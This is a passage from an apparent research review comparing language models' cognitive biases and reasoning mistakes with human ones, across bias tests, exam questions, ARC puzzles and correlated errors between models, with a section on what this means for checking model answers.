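| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is a gain or a loss | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
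| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in humans, while framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion had the opposite effect in all seven models. With so few items per bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after Kraishan corrected for the number of tests.

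The loss-aversion score is hard to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who chose the option with the best average payoff would also get a negative score on these items, so the models may have been calculating well rather than showing a reversed bias. This explanation doesn't obviously extend to framing, where an ideal reasoner would ignore the wording and score zero.

Jhang found a smaller reversal in *hindsight bias*. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were given an outcome and then had to disregard it, they rated it slightly less likely than they did without that information. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang's experiment doesn't identify the cause.

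The two researchers disagree about anchoring. In Jhang's tests, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved towards random numbers. But the questions asked for facts, and GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of them correctly, which makes an anchor easy to ignore. Kraishan's managers had no fact to remember and weren't told that the anchor was random. So the newer models may be less biased, or Jhang's questions may have been less likely to trigger the bias.

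Kraishan found no sign that more reasoning reduces models' biases. Psychologists often attribute human biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can correct, so more reasoning should also reduce models' biases if models work similarly. But the reasoning models' scores were slightly further from zero than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, though the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer.

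The models did only modest amounts of reasoning, however. Kraishan tried to set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The experiment didn't test what happens when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average.

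In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models stood in for real people in 16 bias experiments and reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects found in the human sample. For the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of money already spent, all but one model showed the opposite. These results are evidence, at least for the models tested, against the idea that newer models have human biases available and suppress them to give good answers. If that were so, the models should be able to produce the biases when asked to imitate people, much as Maia-2 can predict a weak chess player's blunders.

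Another of these tasks involved repeated bets in which one outcome was more likely but not certain. The best strategy is to bet on that outcome every time. Only 30% of people did so, whereas all the models did.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had similar trouble predicting the choices of people who had first gone through a demanding conversation. It often predicted the opposite of the effect that the extra mental load had on them. The older GPT-4.1 matched people most closely.

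### A bias larger than the human one

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to make or advise on decisions in realistic dilemmas. In the first of four studies, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

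Unlike people, the models were also biased toward one of the words "yes" and "no", usually "no". 404 Media lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. In its example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" when asked whether you leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether you stay on the call, which contradicts the first answer.

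*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first version asks whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who answers "no" to both lets the deer live in one case and die in the other, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

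Larger models showed less of this bias. The rate fell from 55% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters to 30% with 27 billion, and from 49% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 11% with 70 billion. It fell less for Qwen3.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it showed the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both versions 23% of the time.

In this test, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that merely prefers the word "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. The rates are also high partly because Lee and colleagues picked morally contested scenarios. On a sample of the scenarios they had left out, the average rate was 12% instead of 30%. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, so only Cheung and colleagues provide evidence that the bias is stronger in models than in humans. None of the models Cheung and colleagues tested is current.

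### More human errors, but not more errors

The tests so far look for one bias at a time. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, instead looked at what kind of mistake a model makes when it gets a logic problem wrong. They relied on the *erotetic theory* of reasoning, which holds that people reason by raising questions and looking for answers to them. One of its standard examples is about cards:

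- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes. This is a mistake, because John might have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally also holds a king. According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two situations they are in. The king appears in only one of them, so people take the second statement as the answer and discard the other possibility too soon.

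Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate new problems. The program combined and altered textbook examples and kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw a false conclusion. Of the first 400 problems, 17 failed a check, leaving 383. The researchers then gave each problem an invented setting, such as an alchemist studying whether "cosmic dust" has magical properties, so that models couldn't rely on familiar wording or knowledge of the world. They asked the models what, if anything, followed, and told them that the answer might be nothing.

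They tested 38 models. Another model translated each answer into formal notation, and software then checked whether it followed logically and whether the theory had predicted it. The main measure was

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all logically wrong answers

The models' strength was measured by their Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. The models answered 40.6% of these problems correctly on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%, and accuracy had practically no correlation with rating. But the stronger a model was, the larger the share of its mistakes that were predicted human fallacies (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.027). For the 19 models with an estimate of training compute, the correlation between this share and compute was 0.49.

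A correlation of 0.36 is moderate, since a straight-line fit accounts for only about 13% of the variation between models. The correlation concerns which mistakes models make. Richardson and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's rating and how many fallacies it produced overall.

Reversing the order of the premises helped, as it often does for people. If "Sally has a king" comes first, no question has been raised yet for it to answer. Reversal turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. The effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a model might have corrected some mistakes if asked again in the original order.

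This is some of the best evidence that models and people share mistakes, because the problems were new and the theory predicted particular wrong answers. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) supports it with similar results from earlier models. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT models against the same theory, which predicted the behaviour of larger models better than that of smaller ones.

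But nobody gave the 383 problems to people, so the "human" fallacies are a theory's predictions. All of the problems were also designed to mislead people, so the study can't show whether models do well where people do. And Chatbot Arena measures what people like, so a high rating might partly result from heavy training on human approval, though the correlation with computing makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

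The models date from early 2025 or before, and Richardson and colleagues allowed the reasoning models only 2,400 tokens of thinking, so current models may do better on such problems.

The pattern partly fits the voting model described earlier, in which the remaining mistakes are ones most people share. But on problems that mislead most people, voting should also lower an AI model's accuracy, and the stronger models here were no less accurate.

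### Which stage of training the biases come from

Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between models, a method they call *cross-tuning*, to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan, which covers more than a thousand kinds of language task. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time to vary details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in each of the twelve trained models.

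If biases came from the instruction data, models tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores, whatever their base. If biases came from pretraining, models with the same base should be similar. Four of the biases show how varied the results were. The scores are averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
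| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

Framing and belief bias clearly follow the base model, whereas loss aversion follows the instruction data. Preference for the status quo follows neither. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seed, but their status quo scores were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27.

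To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the points worked better. One of their measures was the *silhouette score*. For each model it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the grouping is no better than arbitrary. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in six models that other people had made by tuning Llama 2 and Mistral.

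So the base model mattered more than the instruction data. But a score of 0.104 is low. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Much of the variation came from other sources or from an interaction between the two.

The larger problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and the exact prediction task used in training, as well as in the text they read. Any of these could explain the difference in their biases. Both also learned mostly from human-written text, and the experiment included no model that learned from anything else, so it can't show what human text itself contributes. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it cites this experiment for the view that models inherit biases from cognitive errors reflected in human language. Human text alone also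 wouldn't easily explain why belief bias was negative in one base model and positive in the other.

Itzhak and colleagues did not study RLHF either, so their experiment does not measure how much raters' biases add through the reward model. For tuning, they trained only a small addition to the network and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have reduced the influence of the instruction data.

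Other evidence suggests that later training plays a larger role. Before any tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on belief bias for valid arguments, at 0.04 and −0.03. The fully tuned versions released by their developers scored −0.32 and 0.50. Cheung and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas, where the chat version of Llama 3.1 was biased but the base version was not, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

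These findings don't necessarily contradict the cross-tuning results. Pretraining may give a model a bias that appears only after tuning has taught it to answer questions, since an untuned model often answers too erratically for any bias to show. Or tuning may create some biases, as the loss-aversion scores suggest, and pretraining may create others.

A direct test of human text's influence would have to change what the text says about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this on a small scale, in the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favoured Tenits themselves, though less strongly when this cost them more. They favoured Tenits even when the prompt said only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a preference that the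 larger amount alone would explain.

In another experiment, the models read scientific papers that found different amounts of loss aversion in people. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, although the papers described it as a bias. The prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, so the models may have been following instructions. Reading a paper in a prompt is also different from learning from millions of documents in pretraining. Still, the experiments suggest that a model can acquire a human bias from descriptions of it, without examples of people showing it.

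### Famous experiments and other explanations

Many of the original experiments are in textbooks and online, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The problem was whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 attempts at the original problem and incorrectly in all 500 attempts at an edited version, so a test that used only the original would have missed the bias.

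*OptimismBench* (2026) offers a weaker hint of the same thing. Five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases, but they broke a less famous rule in 28% to 33%. That rule says a judged probability should move in only one direction as a dose increases. It may be harder to apply than the conjunction rule, but we can't tell without human scores.

Memory could therefore explain some of the biases that seemed to vanish from earlier chatbots. It is a poor explanation for Jhang's results, because Jhang wrote new character sketches and the best models still avoided the error. It also doesn't explain the fallacies that models committed on Richardson and colleagues' problems, which a program generated.

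Models may make human-like mistakes for different reasons than people do. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If a model's apparent moral bias depends on such details, it probably has little to do with why people are biased.

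*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of models that carry out logical steps. These parts worked on any subject matter but were entangled with knowledge about the world, which could explain why believable conclusions lead models into errors. The pattern seems similar to human belief bias, but the work doesn't establish that the brain uses the same mechanism.

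We can tell whether models make human mistakes without knowing the cause, but the cause matters for predicting what they will do in new situations, because two systems that err for different reasons may behave differently when conditions change. The premise-reversal result is therefore more informative than a matching error alone, because the models and people responded in the same way to a change in the problem.

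Finally, researchers may be less likely to publish tests in which a model shows no bias or a reversed one, which would make models look more human than they are. There is no direct evidence of how common this is. Several of the studies above did report many null or reversed results. Jhang also published the hypotheses before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to leave out hypotheses that fail.

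Kraishan points out that earlier studies did not always distinguish a model that ignores the biasing element from one that shifts in the opposite direction from humans. A test that counts only human-like shifts would record the framing result as no bias, even though the wording changed the models' answers by about a third of the scale.

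## Do models fail on the same questions as people, and in the same way?

Tests for cognitive biases don't show whether models succeed on the same questions as people. To find out, researchers need ordinary questions and a record of how many people answered each one correctly and which wrong answers the others chose. Examination boards collect such records.

### Which exam questions are hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models, from the small Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from four exams. These included 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. There were also 793 from Cambridge tests of English reading and about 2,700 from the SAT, the American college admission test.

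The researchers first showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. The ratings' correlation with the real difficulty averaged only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. But these ratings are judgments about students, and a model could misjudge what students find hard while still finding the same questions hard itself.

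Li and colleagues then gave the 21 models the exams and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, as if the models were a class of students.

| Exam | Difficulty correlation, models and students | Questions that 90% of models solved | Same share among the third that students found hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
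| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On every exam except the medical one, the questions that students found hard were clearly harder for the models too. On the medical exam, the last two columns nearly match, which means that difficulty for students made little difference to the models. This may be because many of its questions test the recall of facts, which is hard for a student and easy for a model.

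On exams, at least, models often do well on questions that students find hard, and it is rare for most models to fail a question that nearly every student can answer. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered wrongly by more than half of the models.

Pooling 21 models of very different strength produces an order of difficulty that depends heavily on which questions separate weak models from strong ones, and that order may not reflect what is hard for any current model. Säuberli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each of 18 open models separately with the people who took the test. On the easiest set of Cambridge reading questions, the difficulty correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. They were mostly lower on other tests, and they were no higher for larger models than for smaller ones. On some history questions for fourth-graders the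 correlation was negative, so models were more confident on the questions that children found harder. Noise in the children's results doesn't explain this, because those results agreed almost perfectly with what item response theory predicts for an average child.

A model can rank questions by difficulty in roughly the right order and still misjudge how hard they are for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. More capable models may be worse at this. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was the best at predicting how hard reading and writing questions were, while the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate their difficulty.

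Outside exams, the order of difficulty can reverse. Kelly and colleagues found that their raters were least accurate on questions about mathematics (76%) and about reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%). The models scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. People had most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Only the order of difficulty is comparable between people and models, not the scores, and selecting questions that models failed could have exaggerated the contrast.

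In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that questions easy for people were also easier for the models of the time. But larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback still made some mistakes in every range of easy questions. This is compatible with the exam results, because Li and colleagues counted an easy question as a failure only if most models got it wrong. A question that one model in five got wrong would not be counted.

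### Which wrong answer models choose

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) examines whether models also make the same mistakes as people. The researchers collected 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. They looked at the wrong answers chosen by Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

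When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most popular wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong answers. Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 mistakes and matched the students on 51.6% of them, while the largest made 435 and matched on 59.3%.

It is fairer to compare the models with students who answered wrongly than with random choice. Liu and colleagues don't report how often those students picked the most popular wrong answer, but their results allow a rough estimate. They scored each of a model's mistakes by dividing the number of students who chose the same answer by the number who chose the most popular wrong answer. The average scores fit a pattern in which the second most popular wrong answer attracts about two thirds as many students as the first, and the third about a sixth as many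 as the first. A student who answered wrongly would then pick the most popular wrong answer about 55% of the time. When these models made a mistake, they picked it about as often.

The match depended on the format. In the figures above, the model saw all the options and chose a letter. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to each option's text on its own, the match fell to between 39% and 44%. Liu and colleagues suggest that students compare the options, which the second format doesn't allow. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the way the options are written.

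Säuberli and colleagues found less similarity in how models and people treat wrong answers. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. Only a few very large models, on one set of questions, came closer to the human answers than a simple rule that gave all wrong options the same probability. The two results are compatible, because a model can pick the most common wrong answer half the time and still give it a probability far from the share of people who choose it.

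### Everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenes. One scene was "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets...", with the choices "warmer" and "colder". The soup isn't on the stove, so it should get colder, but people often chose "warmer". The models tended to make the same mistake. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove.

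People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled them most, scored 61%. The researchers divided the questions into 22 groups by the kind of situation and by whether the missing word was a cause or an outcome. Gemma tended to favour the right word more strongly in the groups where people were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. Within groups, Gemma and people agreed moderately on individual questions, but in 15 of the 22 groups Gemma agreed with individual participants as well as they agreed with each other.

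Small changes in content had large effects on people's answers. 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. In a separate set of near-identical scenes, Gemma's answers varied even more with the content than people's did, and their correlation with human accuracy was 0.40.

Inattention doesn't fully explain these mistakes. In a second group of 70 people, those who had missed a question tended to miss it again when it came up later, and some defended their answers. But Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions leave room for argument. Someone who assumes that every detail in a story matters might reasonably expect the stove to heat the soup. Each question also has only two options, so all wrong answers to it are the same. The study can show that people and models miss the same questions, but not whether they would make the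 same mistake if they could answer freely.

The researchers also found that some of the models' *attention heads*, the parts of a network that pass information between words, reacted to particular objects, such as a painting instead of a mountain. Others reacted to relations, such as north instead of south. Switching off the object heads made Gemma's answers less human-like, by much more than switching off the relation heads did. Gemma's resemblance to people therefore came largely from its sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter. This isn't direct evidence of how people's minds work, since nobody can run the same experiment on them.

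The most accurate models were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, and both avoided many of the mistakes people made. Similarly, the largest models predict people's reading times less well than smaller models do.

### Forgetting like a person

On memory tasks, models show almost no human failures unless someone asks them to. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave 50 people and nine models ten classic memory tasks. When asked to repeat a list of digits, people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20 without error.

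The researchers then told the models to behave like people in an experiment and reminded them that human memory is limited. Most models still did far too well on most tasks. Their mistakes with the digits also differed from human ones. In 87% of their wrong answers, the models gave the right number of digits, compared with 55% for people. A model typically reproduced the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which people rarely do.

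In another version, the model had to summarise what it had seen in four short notes and answer only from those, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four items in mind at once. This brought its scores much closer to people's, but it now tended to cut the list short. One wrong digit followed another 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with the notes. A model can therefore match people's scores without forgetting in the way they do. Because the researchers had to induce these mistakes, they are better evidence of how well models can imitate people than of the mistakes models make by themselves.

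### Turning a wrong answer into a program

Multiple-choice questions limit mistakes to the options listed, but the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) allow almost any mistake. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a hidden rule changes it. The solver must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red, so someone who gives it has found a rule that works for the first two examples but not the third.

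LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, recovered such rules automatically. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language designed for these grids. They showed a language model the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They collected 15 suggestions for each wrong answer, ran them all, and kept only the programs that produced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells if the grid was large. They then deleted any lines that no longer had an effect. In the example, the line that selects the least common shape becomes a line that selects the rightmost one. Running the programs rules out explanations of the person's thinking that sound plausible but don't reproduce the error, though several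 different programs may still produce the same wrong grid.

The human answers came from an earlier experiment with more than 1,700 participants. LeGris and colleagues first removed copied grids and likely slips, such as grids with one or two wrong cells. They then found programs for 49.1% of the remaining wrong attempts. The rest may involve rules further from the correct one, or no consistent rule.

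People's wrong rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On the main set of puzzles, the programs for their mistakes were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. Some of this comes from the method, which can replace or remove lines but can't make a program longer. To measure that effect, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs were only 5.2% shorter. The most common kind of mistake, at 45%, was to do the right thing based on the wrong feature, like choosing a shape by its position instead of its rarity. About a fifth of the recovered rules worked for only some of the examples, most often the first ones. People may stop looking once they have a rule that seems good enough.

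The researchers compared these mistakes with those of two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. People solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt.

| Model | Puzzles solved | How much shorter its wrong rules were than the controls | Mistakes based on the wrong feature | How well classifiers told its mistakes from human ones |
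|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% | 0.68–0.77 for medium and low effort |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% | as above |

Like people, the models oversimplified and picked the wrong feature. GPT-OSS's wrong rules became simpler as it used less effort. This suggests a cause that has little to do with human data. Any solver that has to stop searching early will probably settle for a simple rule that fits some of the evidence.

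For the last column, LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from a model's, using how often each operation appeared in the edited program compared with the correct one. The score is the probability that a classifier correctly ranks one human mistake and one model mistake on the same puzzle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores for the two more accurate models weren't reliably above 0.5, which means their mistakes were hard to tell from human ones. The mistakes of GPT-OSS at lower effort were easier to recognise.

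The mistakes weren't necessarily identical, since the classifiers saw only counts of operations and the test covered just 56 puzzles. Models added arithmetic that didn't belong more often than people did (10–16% of mistakes, against about 5%), and left out a single step of drawing or colouring less often (2–9%, against about 12%).

The models also mostly failed on different puzzles than people did. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between two models. The upper end of the second range is probably inflated, because three of the six pairs compare GPT-OSS with itself at a different level of effort. But that range also includes the pairs that compare Qwen with GPT-OSS, so even the success rates of models from different companies correlated more strongly with each other than with people's.

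People and models also took the test in different forms. People saw coloured grids and filled them in cell by cell, whereas the models wrote out rows of numbers. Some puzzles may be easy to solve as coloured grids but hard to solve as numbers. This could partly explain why difficulty differed between people and models, but not why they made such similar kinds of mistakes.

### Whether models are more like each other

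The puzzle results suggest that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Larger studies of models also suggest that they resemble one another, but most of these studies have no human answers to the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set with four options per question, pairs from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

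Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for company and design. Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy and includes the probabilities a model gives to all the options. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

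This trend has at least two possible explanations besides shared training: some wrong options are tempting, and some official answers are wrong. If two good models both give the correct answer to a question with a faulty answer key, this counts as a shared mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded ones.

The trend may not hold for every kind of question either. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 recent models on common-sense questions with a misleading cue. The five most similar pairs of models were all weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in each of the five least similar pairs.

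Models have been compared with people on forecasting, but the comparison is weak. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. By the usual formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, although Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

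The human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other questions and other people. Spiro also calculates errors by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, errors can be correlated even when forecasts aren't. If two people who know nothing guess independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around 50%, and half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. So the models' correlation of 0.77 is not good evidence that they reason alike, and we can't compare it with the human range unless that range was calculated in the same way.

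Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had overestimated the likelihood of events in roughly the same subjects as the models, most of all technology. The correlation was 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that models inherited human biases from their training data. The idea is plausible, but the correlation is a weak test of it because it rests on only five subjects and fell to −0.28 for later questions.

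### Ceilings, leaked questions and selection

Several features of these studies could make models look more or less like people than they are. One is that models now get most exam questions right. A question that nearly every model solves provides almost no information about which questions are hard for models, and this lowers the difficulty correlation.

We can work out how much this matters for the medical exam, where 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the questions. Suppose the order of difficulty for models is pure noise on those questions but matches the students' order perfectly on the rest. The correlation would then be 0.58. The actual correlation was 0.13, so the ceiling can explain only part of the gap. The problem will grow as models improve. LeGris and colleagues note that the best models now solve nearly all ARC puzzles of this kind, leaving few mistakes to study.

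Leaked questions are harder to rule out. The ARC puzzles are public, and so are programs that solve 400 of them. A model that has memorized a solution will get the puzzle right however hard it is for people, and models trained on the same web pages will tend to get the same puzzles right. Leaks could therefore lower the correlation between people and models while raising the one between models. LeGris and colleagues found this pattern but did not test for leaks. Spiro tested for them by removing the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

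Selecting which puzzles to compare, by contrast, can make people and models look more alike than they are. To compare mistakes, LeGris and colleagues used only the 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had failed at least once. This is sensible, because comparing mistakes on different puzzles would mostly show that the puzzles differ. But it leaves out the cases where people and models were least alike. Suppose a person and a model each fail 30 out of 100 puzzles, with 10 in common. Even if they make identical mistakes on those 10, the model repeats only a third of the person's mistakes. The trends were similar when the researchers used all the mistakes they had recovered, so selection didn't create the tendency to oversimplify.

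The study of students' wrong answers has the same limit. It shows which wrong answers models choose, but not whether models miss the same questions as students.

### What this means for checking answers

When people check a model's work, it helps if they and the model fail on different questions. A person can catch the model's mistakes on questions the person finds easy, and the model can help with questions the person finds hard. But people often have to choose which answers to check closely, and if they choose by how hard a question seems to them, they will often check the wrong ones, because how hard a question is for people correlates so weakly with how hard it is for models.

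The models' difficulty ratings don't reliably predict their own errors either. Li and colleagues tested whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it went on to answer incorrectly. When a question the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the missed question as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

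Mistakes that models share with people are a more serious problem. If a model's wrong answer is the one most mistaken people would choose, a checker who doesn't know the right answer will probably find it convincing. Mistakes that people would never make are easier to notice, if someone looks. So a model that makes fewer but more human mistakes could be safer overall, even though each remaining mistake is harder to catch.

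Using a second model to check the first helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 100 out of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the checker accepts an answer if it matches its own. If their mistakes are independent and random, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and will choose the same wrong answer on about 3. If the checker instead gets half of the questions that the first model misses wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will accept 30 wrong answers instead of about 3.

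Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had gotten wrong. Some graders especially overestimated models from their own company.

Choosing a checker from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others and found that all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. More accurate models tend to resemble the judges more, but the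 preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Models may also struggle to check work that people check well. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines many studies of models that mark students' short answers, found that how often human markers agreed with each other on a question did not reliably predict how well models agreed with the human marks. Some answers that people marked consistently were hard for models, particularly when a child's writing was messy and the marker had to work out what it meant.

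Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues used 12 pairs of models to repeat the experiment in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The strong model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from the weaker model's. If models keep becoming more alike as they improve, they will have less to learn from each other in this way and will be less able to catch each other's mistakes.

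## Mistakes of people and machines in recognising images

Years before anyone measured this in language models, researchers found that image-recognition networks resemble one another more than they resemble people. Most networks in the early comparisons learned from ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. The network gives each category a probability, and training raises the probability of the label a person chose. These classifiers get no captions, ratings or explanations, so they show what human labels alone pass on to a network.

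### Which pictures they get wrong

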